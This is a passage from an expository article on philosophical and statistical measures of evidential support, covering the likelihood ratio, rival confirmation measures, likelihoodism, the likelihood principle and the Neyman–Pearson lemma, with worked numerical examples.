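| "Black" as evidence for the seven of spades | 0.02 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| "Seven of spades" as evidence for red | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.51 |

The measure s fails because it gives 0.51 and −0.51 in the top two rows. The measure r fails because it gives 2 both when the seven of spades is evidence for black and when black is evidence for the seven of spades. It also lacks the symmetry between black and red, which would require a value of 1/2 where r gives 0. Only d and l give the pattern that Eells and Fitelson want in every row.

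The judgements that eliminate s and r are hard to deny as claims about how much we learn from the card. The symmetry between black and red is less secure. Eells and Fitelson argue that any belief gained by one of two exhaustive alternatives must come from the other, but they admit that the argument is not definitive. They do not need it to reject s and r, which fail on the other judgements. Both d and l pass the tests, so the tests support l only in combination with a separate objection to d.

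### Zalabardo's argument by elimination

José Zalabardo offered such an objection in 2009, comparing a rise in probability from one in a billion to one in 100 with a rise from 26% to 27%. In G. N. Schlesinger's original version, the first rise is in the chance that a type of aircraft will crash, after an inspection reveals a flaw, and the second is in the chance that glider troops will die on a mission, after a report of unusual weather. The measure d is about the same for both, but l is about ten million for the aircraft and 1.05 for the gliders.

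Zalabardo compared d, r, l and the difference between the two likelihoods, P(E|H) − P(E|not-H). His argument runs as follows:

1. The aircraft inspection provides stronger support than the weather report, which eliminates d.
2. For any one hypothesis, the evidence that leads to a higher posterior probability is stronger, which eliminates the difference between the likelihoods.
3. Suppose H₁ makes E₁ exactly as probable as H₂ makes E₂, but E₁ is less probable if H₁ is false than E₂ is if H₂ is false. Then E₁ supports H₁ more than E₂ supports H₂. This eliminates r.

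Only l remains. Roche points out in *Confirmation, increase in probability, and the likelihood ratio measure* that the argument also needs the unstated premise that at least one measure on the list is adequate.

Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, accept the conclusion but think that the third premise conflicts with the reasoning behind the first. They compare two cases:

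| | P(E given H) | P(E given not-H) | Before | After | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 2.5% | 67% | 98.7% | 1.5 | 38 |
| Case 2 | 95% | 3.3% | 10% | 76% | 7.6 | 28.5 |

The third premise implies that the evidence is stronger in case 1. But the aircraft inspection seemed impressive because it made a crash many times more probable, and by that standard the evidence is much stronger in case 2.

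Glass and McCartney therefore restrict the third premise to two hypotheses and a single piece of evidence. Under the restricted premise, if both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence gives more support to the one whose negation makes the evidence less probable. The conflict cannot arise here because r, which equals P(E|H) / P(E), is the same for both hypotheses. For the same reason, r violates the restricted premise.

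The starlight example is such a case, because adding the claim about radioactive water left P(E|H) unchanged but raised P(E|not-H). The new premise therefore implies that the data support the gravity hypothesis alone more than they support the conjunction.

Two hypotheses that make the evidence equally probable can differ in P(E|not-H) only if they have different priors. When the evidence supports both, the one with the higher prior has the lower P(E|not-H). The new premise therefore requires that the evidence give more support to the hypothesis that was already more probable, which defenders of r deny.

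Glass and McCartney support the likelihood ratio measure by deriving it from the *weak likelihood principle*. Under this principle, evidence supports H₁ more than H₂ if it is at least as probable given H₁ as given H₂, no more probable given not-H₁ than given not-H₂, and at least one of these two pairs of probabilities is unequal. James Joyce considers the principle essential to any Bayesian account of evidence. Festa and Cevolani disagree. They constructed a measure that violates the principle even though it always rises with the posterior probability, and they argue that the intuitions behind their measure are appealing.

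### Roche's reply

Roche first found a technical flaw in Glass and McCartney's premise. Suppose the evidence is impossible under both hypotheses, but has a probability of 1% if the first is false and 2% if the second is false. The likelihood ratio is 0 in both cases, so l itself violates the premise. Roche suggests limiting the premise to evidence that is possible under both hypotheses, but worries that the change may look ad hoc. The change seems harmless whatever one's methodological views, since evidence that refutes two hypotheses refutes them equally.

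The more serious objection is Roche's argument that l fails on each of four meanings of "making a hypothesis more probable." The increase could be measured from P(H) or from P(H|not-E), and its size could be absolute or relative to the largest increase possible.

The likelihood ratio fails as a measure of confirmation if confirmation means the absolute change in a hypothesis's probability. Evidence that proves a hypothesis has an infinite likelihood ratio whether the hypothesis started at 1% or at 99%, but it raises the probability by 99 percentage points in the first case and by 1 in the second.

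The relative reading that starts from P(H) suits the likelihood ratio better, because evidence that proves a hypothesis then has the maximum strength whatever the hypothesis's initial probability. But Roche compares evidence that raises a probability from 1% to 99% with evidence that raises it from about 0.00004% to 1%. The likelihood ratio is about 9,800 in the first case and 23,600 in the second. Roche then alters the second case step by step so that the posterior probability falls towards zero while the likelihood ratio grows without limit. If maximum support means proof, a measure should not approach its maximum as the hypothesis becomes almost certainly false.

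Defenders of l can answer that the evidence in these cases is strong and the hypothesis was extremely improbable to begin with. Joe's heroin test had the same structure on a smaller scale. They can also propose a fifth meaning, which Roche's conclusion leaves room for, on which the increase is the distance between the prior and the posterior on the log-odds scale. Heckerman proved that log l is exactly this distance. This makes l a coherent measure of increase, but it does not give anyone who prefers percentage points a reason to switch.

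### Milne's case for the ratio measure

In 1996 Peter Milne argued that log r is "the one true measure of confirmation", the only one that meets five conditions. The intuition behind his case concerns two theories that both entail an observation, which then occurs. Milne writes that the observation is "powerless to discriminate" between the theories, and concludes that it must support them equally. Among d, r and l, only r always gives equal support to hypotheses that make the evidence equally probable.

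Steel (2007), in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory and the Likelihood Principle*, objects that no meaning of "discriminate" makes this argument work. If the word means supporting one theory and opposing the other, the observation doesn't discriminate, but it could still support one theory more than the other. If it means supporting the two to different degrees, the argument is circular. If it means standing in a different logical relation to each, the observation sometimes discriminates. For example, evidence can prove a hypothesis H without proving the conjunction of H with an irrelevant claim, even though both make the evidence equally probable.

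The formal argument for log r is no more decisive. *Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* (Huber 2008) showed that a slight variation of the argument yields log l instead. Proving that only one measure satisfies a set of conditions therefore gives that measure weak support when a similar set favours a rival.

Milne's intuition is still correct when two rival theories are compared with each other. If both make an observation equally probable, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the observation leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged and gives no reason to prefer either. The measure l instead compares each theory with its own negation.

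### Confirmation as partial proof

Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez defend their measure Z by treating confirmation as a generalisation of logical proof. Z scores supporting evidence by the share of the doubt it removes, and opposing evidence by the share of the hypothesis's probability it removes, with a minus sign. Z therefore runs from −1 for refutation to 1 for proof. Shortliffe and Buchanan had proposed the same formula much earlier, as a "certainty factor" for computer programs that imitate experts.

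Crupi and colleagues also infer from logic that opposition should be equal in both directions, while support need not be. If E refutes H, then H refutes E, because the two cannot both be true. But if E proves H, it does not follow that H proves E, as the seven of spades shows. In the original group of 2,030 people, a negative stool test counts against cancer, and cancer counts against a negative test. Z is −0.63 in both directions, while l is 0.37 when the negative test is the evidence and 0.055 when cancer is.

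The disputed step is the inference that a symmetry of refutation must also hold for weaker disconfirmation. Glass and McCartney reply that l has the right symmetry when one statement refutes the other, and that a generalisation of logic may require no more than this. Nothing in logic shows that the symmetry must also hold when the evidence only lowers a probability, and it is hard to judge intuitively whether cancer disconfirms a negative test as strongly as a negative test disconfirms cancer.

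Z also gives the wrong answer about Schlesinger's aircraft. It is 0.010 for the inspection and 0.0135 for the glider troops' news about the weather, so by this measure the weather news is the stronger evidence. Defenders of Z could correctly reply that neither piece of evidence comes close to proof, but the inspection still seems much more important.

Z also has a problem with mixed evidence. Suppose one finding halves the doubt about a hypothesis (Z = 0.5) and the next halves its probability (Z = −0.5). A hypothesis that starts at 20% rises to 60% and falls to 30%, so the two findings together support it, with a Z of 0.125. A hypothesis that starts at 50% rises to 75% and falls to 37.5%, so findings with the same two Z values together count against it, with a Z of −0.25. Z therefore violates Heckerman's third premise, which d, r and l all satisfy, so anyone who has to combine several findings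 has good reason to avoid Z.

### What people's judgements can settle

In the psychological study *Comparison of Confirmation Measures* (2007), Tentori, Crupi and two colleagues also compared the formulas with people's judgements of how strongly evidence bears on a hypothesis.

A close match would show that a formula describes how people judge evidence, but not that they ought to judge it that way. The physicians who treated bacterial growth in lung fluid as evidence four times as strong as published studies suggest were making a mistake, and Edwards's students made different mistakes with poker chips. A formula that matched either group's answers would reproduce that group's mistakes.

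Such experiments do bear on the philosophical arguments in one respect, because they can test the intuitions that some of them rely on. The first premise of Zalabardo's argument is an intuition about aircraft and gliders, and Eells and Fitelson rely on intuitions about cards. If most people did not share an intuition, a philosopher could no longer present it as common ground and would need to argue for it.

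### Evidence that is already known

Evidence often continues to support a belief long after we have become sure of it, but d, r and l all shrink towards their neutral values as the evidence becomes certain. Philosophers call this the *problem of old evidence*. Christensen illustrates it with a die that someone has rolled out of sight. The hypothesis is that the number is odd, and the evidence is that it is 1, 2 or 3. An observer who at first has no information then becomes 99% sure that the number is 1, 2 or 3:

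| Probability of the evidence | Probability of "odd" | d | r | l | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.167 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 66.3% | 0.003 | 1.005 | 1.015 | 0.33 |

The evidence is the observer's only reason for thinking that "odd" is more probable than "even", yet l is almost neutral in the bottom row. The same thing can happen in cases that don't involve dice. If the evidence has a probability of 99% and the hypothesis one of 75%, then P(E|not-H) must be at least 96%, so l cannot exceed about 1.04.

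One response is to count the support that the evidence gave when the person first learned it. Christensen rejects this. In his example, the walker is already nearly certain from the droppings that deer live in the wood, and then finds a shed antler. The antler raises the probability very little because it came second. But it is as good a sign of deer as the droppings, and the order in which the walker found them should not matter.

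Another response is to use the probabilities that the person would have had without knowing the evidence. But there may be no definite answer to what those probabilities would have been. In some cases, the person would have lacked the evidence only because of something that also made them think irrationally.

Christensen's own measure, s, stays at 0.33 in the die example, but it solves only part of the problem. Once the walker has found the droppings, the presence of deer is almost certain with or without the antler, so s for the antler falls close to zero. When the walker has found both, s is close to zero for each, although together they are the walker's whole reason for believing that there are deer. Christensen concludes that people intuitively distinguish specific evidence from background assumptions, and that no measure calculated only from a person's current probabilities can make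 this distinction.

The problem has a practical solution for medical tests. A doctor who has read a positive result is certain of it, but the test's sensitivity and specificity come from a study of other patients, so the likelihood ratio stays at 7.4. This is a version of the second response, and it works because the study supplies the probabilities for someone who does not yet know the result. A scientist assessing a new theory against familiar observations usually has no such study, and must decide how probable those observations would have seemed to someone who had not made them.

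### One measure or several

Steel doubts that any single measure is best for every purpose, but does not think all of them are acceptable. Scientists cannot record everything, so a theory of evidence should identify which details they can safely leave out. Suppose an experiment consists of independent trials, each with the same chance of success. The number of successes then leads to the same posterior probabilities as the full sequence of results, so a scientist can record only the number without losing anything relevant to the hypothesis.

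Steel turns this into an argument against s:

1. If learning one thing rather than another can make no difference to any decision that depends on whether H is true, the two support H equally.
2. A rational person chooses by weighing the outcomes of each action by their probabilities, so two pieces of evidence that lead to the same probability of H lead to the same decisions.

Two pieces of evidence that lead to the same posterior probability for H therefore support H equally. This holds if support is measured by d, r or l, but not if it is measured by s. In Steel's example, a full record and a summary of it both raise the probability of a hypothesis to 80%, but s is 0.27 for the full record and 0.40 for the summary.

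The argument depends mainly on its first premise, and a critic could say that this premise applies only to evidence we are sure of. If a person is unsure whether E is true, P(H|not-E) can also affect decisions, and s takes account of it. Steel replies that a result still in serious doubt is not yet evidence. According to Steel, Joyce agrees that s is a poor measure of what we gain by learning something, but still uses it to measure how far a current belief depends on evidence we already have. If s is used this way, the card and the summary are no objection to it, because they concern what we gain by learning.

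Steel finds no equally general argument for choosing between d, r and l. One objection to r is that it gives a hypothesis the same support with or without an irrelevant claim attached. This objection matters when scientists compare large theories or ask whether to add a claim to a theory. It does not arise when they estimate a quantity, such as the year in which people abandoned an archaeological site, because each hypothesis is then a value of that quantity, with no irrelevant claim attached.

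Suppose there are three possible dates for the site, with prior probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%, and a laboratory measurement has a probability of 10%, 10% and 2.5% on the three dates respectively:

| | Before | After | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date A | 20% | 29% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Date B | 40% | 57% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Date C | 40% | 14% | 0.36 | 0.25 |

Dates A and B predict the measurement equally well, so r is the same for both. But l is higher for B, because "not A" and "not B" are composite hypotheses that weight the remaining dates differently. "Not A" gives equal weight to B, which predicts the measurement well, and C, which predicts it badly. "Not B" gives C twice the weight of A, so it predicts the measurement less well than "not A" does. An archaeologist with different priors for the three dates would calculate different values of l from the same measurement. The values of r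 would change too, but r for A divided by r for B would always be 1, the likelihood ratio between the two dates.

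## Evidence between rival hypotheses without prior probabilities

Medical tests have the same problem as the archaeologist's dates: the likelihood ratio of a hypothesis against its negation can depend on prior probabilities. Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with a disease, 5% of healthy people and 60% of people with a similar disease. The hypothesis that a patient does not have the disease is then a composite of "healthy" and "has the similar disease", and its likelihood is a weighted average:

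P(E|not-H) = 5% × share who are healthy + 60% × share who have the similar disease

Both shares are of the people without the disease. The last column of the table applies each ratio to a patient with a 20% chance of having the disease.

| People with the similar disease, as a share of those without the disease | Positive tests among those without the disease | LR+ | Probability of disease, from 20% |
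|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 18 | 82% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 8.6 | 68% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 2.8 | 41% |

LR+ depends on how common the alternatives to the disease are relative to each other, though not on how common the disease is. Those relative frequencies are prior probabilities, so LR+ still depends on priors.

In medicine, investigators can count how many patients have each condition, but a physicist has no comparable counts for judging how strongly an observation of starlight supports general relativity. The hypothesis that general relativity is false covers every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of, so the probability of the observation given that hypothesis is largely a guess.

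Some statisticians and philosophers, called *likelihoodists*, avoid the problem by comparing only named hypotheses, each of which fixes the probability of the evidence. In the medical example, they would report a ratio of 18 for the disease against good health and 1.5 for the disease against the similar disease. Neither ratio changes with the mix of patients. A positive result is therefore strong evidence against good health but hardly helps the doctor distinguish the two diseases.

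### The law of likelihood

Likelihoodists base this practice on the *law of likelihood*. Evidence E supports H over K if P(E|H) is greater than P(E|K), and the ratio of the two measures how strong the support is.

The statistician R. A. Fisher introduced the term "likelihood" in 1921, and George Barnard developed the idea in the 1940s. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the law of likelihood in 1965. The geneticist A. W. F. Edwards wrote the book *Likelihood* in 1972, and the statistician Richard Royall published an influential defence of the law in 1997. According to *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026), likelihoodists thought Bayesian statistics too subjective and its main competitor, which judges methods by their error rates, too concerned with decisions.

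Royall distinguished three questions about an observation: what to believe, what to do, and how to interpret the observation as evidence for one hypothesis over another. Rohde describes a physician who faces these questions with Royall's own example, a diagnostic test that is positive in 95% of infected people and 2% of uninfected people. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* explains that the law of likelihood answers only the question about evidence, here with a ratio of 47.5 in favor of infection if the test is positive. To answer the question about belief, likelihoodists accept a prior that comes from an observed frequency, such as the share of people who have the infection, but object to one that expresses only someone's opinion.

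Royall interpreted likelihood ratios by comparing them with draws from an urn. Suppose the urn contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones, and someone draws balls one at a time, putting each one back. A white ball is twice as probable if all the balls are white as if half are, so three in a row give a ratio of 2³, or 8, and five in a row give 2⁵, or 32. Royall used these two ratios as benchmarks. *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* (2023) calls 8 moderate evidence and 32 strong evidence, and treats them as an aid to communication, not as cut-offs. The stool test's ratio of 7.4 is slightly weaker evidence than three white balls in a row.

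Hacking came to doubt that the same likelihood ratio always represents the same strength of evidence. In a 1972 review of A. W. F. Edwards's book, he imagined an army that captures an enemy tank with the serial number 2176. The numbers start at 1, and each tank is equally likely to be captured. If the enemy made *N* tanks, the chance of capturing this one was 1/*N*, so the best-supported hypothesis is the smallest possible total, 2,176. The likelihood ratio favoring that total over 3,000 is 3,000/2,176, or about 1.4. A measurement with normally distributed errors could produce the same likelihood ratio for two hypotheses about an object's length, but Hacking was not inclined to call the support equal in the two cases.

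In reply, the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows that in both cases the evidence multiplies the odds between the two hypotheses by 1.4, whatever the odds were before. The tank result seems strange because 2,176 is an implausible total, but a ratio of 1.4 is weaker evidence than half a white ball and should not persuade anyone that the total is 2,176.

### Hypotheses that cover a range

Comparing only named hypotheses is restrictive, because researchers often want to test a range of values. In one of Royall's examples, a new treatment succeeds in 9 of 17 patients. The old treatment succeeded in about 20%, and the researchers hoped that the new one would succeed in 80% or more. A success rate of θ gives the observed sequence of results a probability of θ⁹ × (1 − θ)⁸, so the likelihood ratio for 80% against 20% is

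(0.8/0.2)⁹ × (0.2/0.8)⁸ = 4

The researchers would probably also like to know whether the success rate is above 20%. They can't answer this with Royall's law, because "above 20%" includes rates that fit the results badly, such as 90%. The results are 22 times as probable if the rate is 20% as they are if it is 90%.

In *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, Mayo (2018) finds this an odd reason to withhold judgement. Someone who concludes that the rate is above 20% means only that it is higher by some amount, not that every higher rate fits the data better. Nine successes in 17 would be surprising at any rate of 20% or less, so the conclusion seems reasonable.

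A likelihoodist who wants to answer the question must decide how to represent the range. Here is how three choices compare with a rate of exactly 20%:

| Hypothesis about the new treatment | Likelihood ratio against 20% |
|---|---|
| The best-fitting rate above 20%, which is 53% | 91 |
| Any rate from 20% to 100%, all equally probable | 33 |
| Any rate from 80% to 100%, all equally probable | 0.57 |

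The method in the top row, the *generalized likelihood ratio*, compares the best-fitting members of the two ranges. It needs no priors, and *A Likelihood Perspective on Dose-Finding Study Designs in Oncology* applies a version of the law for composite hypotheses to cancer trials. But *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) objects that the best-fitting value is a "cherry-picked alternative", which makes the evidence against the other hypothesis look as strong as possible. The ratio of 91 also can't be read simply as a comparison of probabilities, because "above 20%" does not by itself assign the results a probability. *Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) makes a similar objection to *profile likelihood*, which uses the best fit within each composite hypothesis and in general is not a likelihood.

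The other two rows do compare probabilities, but only by assigning a prior to every rate in the range. The results favour a new treatment whose rate could be anywhere above 20%, and count slightly against one that meets the researchers' hopes. Royall avoids these priors by reporting which individual rates fit the results well. All rates from 29% to 76% have a likelihood at least one eighth of the highest, so by Royall's lower benchmark the results are not strong evidence against any of them.

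### The likelihood principle

The *likelihood principle* is easily confused with the law of likelihood, which uses one result to compare two hypotheses. According to the principle, two results carry the same evidence about a set of hypotheses if the probability of one result is the same multiple of the probability of the other under every hypothesis.

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, give an example with 9 successes and 3 failures in 12 trials. One researcher might have planned to stop after 12 trials, and another to stop at the third failure. For a success rate of θ, the probabilities of the two results are

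fixed number of trials: 220 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

stopping at the third failure: 55 × θ⁹ × (1 − θ)³

The first probability is four times the second whatever θ is. The factor of four cancels out of every likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio favouring a rate of 75% over a rate of 50% is 4.8 under either plan. A standard significance test treats the plans differently. If the true rate is 50%, the probability of a result at least this favourable is 7.3% under the first plan and about 3.3% under the second. A researcher who requires less than 5% would announce a discovery only under the second plan, although the patients' results were identical.

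In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived the likelihood principle from two weaker principles that most statisticians then accepted. *Conditionality* states that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to perform, only the one performed matters. *Sufficiency* states that omitting a detail from a record loses no evidence if, given the rest of the record, that detail is equally probable under every hypothesis.

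The proof works as follows for the 12 trials:

1. Imagine that a coin toss chose between the two plans, and that the result was 9 successes and 3 failures. The probability that the researcher was following the first plan is 220/275, or 80%, whatever the success rate.
2. By sufficiency, the record can therefore omit which plan the researcher followed, so the two possible results of this combined experiment carry the same evidence.
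3. By conditionality, each carries the same evidence as it would if the researcher had chosen that plan without a coin toss.

A statistician who rejects the conclusion has to reject or restrict one of these principles. Birnbaum himself later came close to abandoning the likelihood principle because it gave no control over the probability of misleading results.

Someone can accept the likelihood principle without accepting the law of likelihood. Bayesians generally accept the principle, because proportional likelihoods lead to the same posterior probabilities, but many of them measure support in ways that conflict with the law. Steel finds a strong Bayesian argument for the principle but none for the claim that hypotheses with equal likelihoods receive equal support. That claim is Milne's intuition about the ratio measure.

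### Hypotheses made to fit the evidence

The law of likelihood also appears to make strong evidence too easy to find. Royall imagines shuffling an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turning over the top one, which is the ace of diamonds. The probability of this is 1/52 if the pack is normal and 1 if it consists of 52 aces of diamonds. The likelihood ratio therefore favours the trick pack by a factor of 52, well above Royall's higher benchmark. If the card had been the four of clubs, the ratio would have been just as high for a pack of 52 fours of clubs.

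Royall accepts this conclusion. The card is strong evidence for the trick pack over the normal one, but hardly anyone will believe in the trick pack, because it was so improbable to begin with. Royall adds that the card is evidence against the normal pack only in comparison with this rival.

Priors can also show why the ratio of 52 seems wrong. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the pack consists of 52 identical cards, with all 52 kinds of trick pack equally probable. The probability that every card is the ace of diamonds is then about 0.02%. Drawing the ace of diamonds raises it to 1%, because the card rules out the other 51 kinds. But the probability that the pack is a trick pack of some kind is still 1%. "Some trick pack" is a composite hypothesis that gives the ace of diamonds a probability of 1/52, the same as a normal pack does, so drawing that card is no evidence of a trick.

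This is a better answer than Royall's, because it explains the intuition that the card gives no reason for suspicion. But it needs a prior for each kind of trick pack, so Royall could not use it without abandoning the restriction to named hypotheses.

Barnard described the most extreme rival as the hypothesis that things "just had to turn out the way they actually did". If a treatment succeeds with the first, second and fourth of four patients and fails with the third, one can always suppose that it was bound to produce exactly those results. This hypothesis has a likelihood of 1, whereas a constant success rate of 80% has a likelihood of only 0.10, and one of 20% has 0.0064.

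*The likelihood principle does not entail a ‘sure thing’* (2015) argues that this problem comes from misunderstanding the scope of the likelihood principle or from specifying the statistical model badly. A model that assumes the same success rate for every patient does not include hypotheses that fix each patient's outcome separately. In that model, the best-fitting rate is 75%, and its likelihood is only 1.03 times that of 80%. This is a good reply when researchers have independent grounds for the model, but it does not help with the trick pack, which is a coherent hypothesis about the same single draw.

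### Mayo's objection

Mayo objects mainly to the method in the trick pack example, not to the improbability of the hypothesis. Even if the pack is normal, a person who chooses the rival hypothesis after seeing the card will always find a likelihood ratio of 52 against the normal pack. A method that is certain to produce such evidence against a true hypothesis has not tested that hypothesis.

Turing's result about average ratios makes the complaint precise. If the pack is normal and someone proposes before the draw that every card is the ace of diamonds, the ratio in favour of that hypothesis is 52 one time in 52 and 0 otherwise, an average of 1. If the person sees the card first and then proposes that every card matches it, the ratio is always 52. When both hypotheses are named in advance, the probability of a ratio of 52 or more in favour of the false one is at most 1 in 52, but this limit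 does not apply when the rival is chosen to fit the evidence.

Mayo gives three reasons why assigning a low prior to a hypothesis does not adequately correct for having found it by searching the results. First, the hypothesis may be just as believable as if researchers had proposed it before the experiment, but it has passed an easier test. Second, people find explanations made up afterwards very convincing, so they may not give them low priors. Third, searching the results makes the test less able to detect a mistake, and a low prior describes the hypothesis rather than the test.

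Suppose researchers in a drug trial measure 20 outcomes, such as pain, sleep and blood pressure. Each has an 80% chance of a positive result if the drug affects it and a 5% chance if it does not. Only sleep shows a positive result. The likelihood ratio for "the drug affects only sleep" against "the drug affects nothing" is 0.80/0.05, or 16. It would also be 16 if the researchers had planned to study only sleep.

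But about one positive result in 20 is exactly what a useless drug would produce. For each of the other 19 outcomes, the hypothesis that the drug affects only that one has a ratio of 0.20/0.95, or 0.21. If the drug was equally likely to affect any one of the 20, the ratio for "the drug affects one of them" is the average:

(16 + 19 × 0.21) / 20 = 1

The trial is therefore no evidence that the drug does anything. As with the trick pack, the ratio of 16 is correct for the specific hypothesis it was calculated for, but misleading if read as evidence that the drug works. Averaging over the outcomes corrects this misreading by using priors, while Mayo would correct it by considering how often the search would find something. A likelihoodist who does neither can only report all 20 comparisons and rely on the reader to see that the ratio is misleading.

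Mayo's objection is weaker when the researchers named both hypotheses beforehand. Berger and Wolpert describe two experiments, each with three possible results:

| Result | First experiment, if H | First experiment, if K | Second experiment, if H | Second experiment, if K | Likelihood ratio in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 26% | 2.6% | 10 |
| 2 | 5% | 5.5% | 73% | 80.3% | 0.91 |
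| 3 | 5% | 85.5% | 1% | 17.1% | 0.06 |

A researcher who accepts H after result 1 and K after either other result will reject a true H 10% of the time in the first experiment and 74% of the time in the second. But by the likelihood principle, result 1 is equally strong evidence in both experiments.

Berger and Wolpert agree that the first experiment is the better choice. If H is true, its expected weight of evidence is 8.4 decibans, against 2.2 for the second. But once the second experiment has produced result 1, its 74% error rate is a poor guide to the strength of that result, because the rate mostly describes result 2, the usual uninformative result, which did not occur.

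### Fitelson's objection

Fitelson (2007), in *Likelihoodism, Bayesianism, and relational confirmation*, argues that the law of likelihood conflicts with another plausible condition on support: if evidence proves one hypothesis but not another, it should favour the one it proves. Suppose a card from a normal pack is a spade. This proves that the card is black, but leaves only a 1 in 13 chance that it is the ace of spades. The probability of a spade is 100% if the card is the ace of spades and 50% if the card is black, so by the law the evidence favours the ace of spades by a factor of 2.

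Likelihoodists can reply that the law applies only to hypotheses that cannot both be true, whereas a card can be both black and the ace of spades. This restriction removes the conflict, because evidence that proves one of two incompatible hypotheses refutes the other and gives it a likelihood of 0. The ace of spades can instead be compared with "a black card other than the ace of spades". Learning that the card is a spade changes the odds between these two from 1:25 to 1:12, a factor of about 2.1, which equals the likelihood ratio.

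Even with this restriction, the law disagrees with some measures of confirmation. Suppose the archaeologist's measurement has a probability of 10.5% on date A, instead of 10%, and the same probabilities as before on dates B and C. According to the law, the measurement now favours A over B by a factor of 1.05. But the probability of A rises by 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%, while that of B rises by 16 points, from 40% to 56%. The likelihood ratio of each date against its own negation is also higher for B, at 1.9 compared with 1.7 for A.

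Both descriptions are correct. The evidence slightly favors A over B, and it favors B more strongly over everything else. An archaeologist choosing between A and B needs the first comparison, while one who wants to know whether B is true needs the second.

### From comparison to belief

A comparison between two hypotheses can also favour one that fits the data badly. In the trial with 9 successes in 17, the data favour an 80% success rate over a 20% rate by a factor of 4, but they favour a 50% rate over the 80% rate by a factor of 22. Reporting only the ratio of 4 would be accurate but would give the wrong impression of the treatment.

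More comparisons solve this problem if one of the hypotheses is close to the truth. But they do not show when all the hypotheses are wrong, as they would be if the treatment worked well on the early patients and badly on the later ones. Checking for this requires a way to judge a single hypothesis, such as "the success rate was constant", without a serious rival. Chugg and colleagues list this as a direct disagreement between the statistical schools. Those who judge methods by error rates want evidence against a single hypothesis, while likelihoodists deny that such evidence exists.

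They also describe a case that makes the likelihoodist position hard to maintain. One can test whether a string of bits is random by trying to compress it with a program such as zip. Suppose the rival to the hypothesis of random coin tosses gives each string a probability of (1/2)ᵏ, where k is the number of bits in the compressed version. If the program shortens a string by 20 bits, the string is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable under this rival as under random coin tosses. The bits are almost certainly not random, but nobody would conclude that zip describes how they arose.

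The rival in this example is as artificial as the trick pack, but the program existed before anyone saw the string, and no program can shorten more than a small fraction of all possible strings by 20 bits. A likelihood ratio can therefore be good evidence against a hypothesis even when nobody believes the alternative, as long as nobody used the evidence to choose the alternative.

None of these comparisons establishes how probable a hypothesis is. Royall leaves readers to combine the reported ratio with their own prior odds, which works well for two specific hypotheses, but a single ratio is not enough for a range of them. A reader who thinks the new treatment could have any success rate above 20% needs the ratio of 33, while one who thinks it must succeed in at least 80% of patients if it is better at all needs the ratio of 0.57. Researchers can serve both readers by publishing the likelihood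 of every success rate, but each reader then has to decide how much weight to give each rate.

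## The likelihood ratio as a rule for choosing between hypotheses

A drug regulator must approve or refuse a new treatment even when the evidence is weak. In Royall's terms, the regulator is asking what to do, and the law of likelihood does not cover that question. In the 1930s the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the best way to choose between two specific hypotheses is to compare their likelihood ratio with a threshold.

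### Error rates and power

Browner and Newman (1987), in *Are All Significant P Values Created Equal*, explain such rules to doctors by comparing a study to a diagnostic test. The effect researchers look for, such as a difference between two ulcer drugs, corresponds to the disease. The *null hypothesis* K is that there is no difference, and the rival H is that there is one. Rejecting K corresponds to a positive test result.

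| Diagnostic test | Study |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | α, the probability of rejecting K if K is true (a type I error) |
| Share of cases missed | β, the probability of not rejecting K if H is true (a type II error) |
| Sensitivity | Power, or 1 − β |
| LR+ = sensitivity / false positive rate | Power / α |

Goodman (1993) reports that medical studies usually set α at 0.05 and β below 0.20. A study with α = 0.05 and power of 0.80 has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.05, or 16. Browner and Newman's example of a needle biopsy for breast cancer, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, has the same ratio. A positive biopsy raises the probability of cancer from 50% to 94% for an older woman with a firm lump, but only from 1% to 14% for a younger woman with several soft ones. Likewise, rejecting K in such a study makes a plausible research hypothesis very probable but leaves an implausible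 one improbable. Researchers in one study found a link between coffee and pancreatic cancer that they called unexpected, and later studies, including one of their own, failed to confirm it.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, began with a disagreement over whether probability could show that stars that look close together form a real group. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand had doubted that it could. Neyman and Pearson agreed that a low probability alone cannot show this, since any exact arrangement of stars is extremely improbable if chance placed them. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not lead to errors too often in the long run.

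Their method is to set a limit on α and then find the rule with the most power. Suppose a blood test has five possible results, and a doctor wants to treat as many sick people as possible while treating no more than 5% of healthy people:

| Result | Healthy people (K) | Sick people (H) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| B | 4% | 32% | 8 |
| C | 5% | 35% | 7 |
| D | 2% | 1% | 0.5 |
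| E | 88% | 12% | 0.14 |

C is the most common result in sick people, but treating everyone whose result is C uses up the 5% and reaches only 35% of the sick. Treating everyone whose result is A or B also uses up the 5% but reaches 52% of the sick. D is rare in healthy people but even rarer in sick ones, so it is a poor reason to treat. The doctor should start with the results that are most common in sick people relative to healthy ones.

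The Neyman–Pearson lemma makes this general. If K and H each fix the probability of every result, no rule with the same α has more power than one that rejects K when the likelihood ratio P(E|H) / P(E|K) reaches a threshold *c*. To prove this, let R be the set of results that reach the threshold, and S any other set with the same α:

1. Set aside the results that R and S share. The rest of R and the rest of S are equally probable if K is true. Call this probability *q*.
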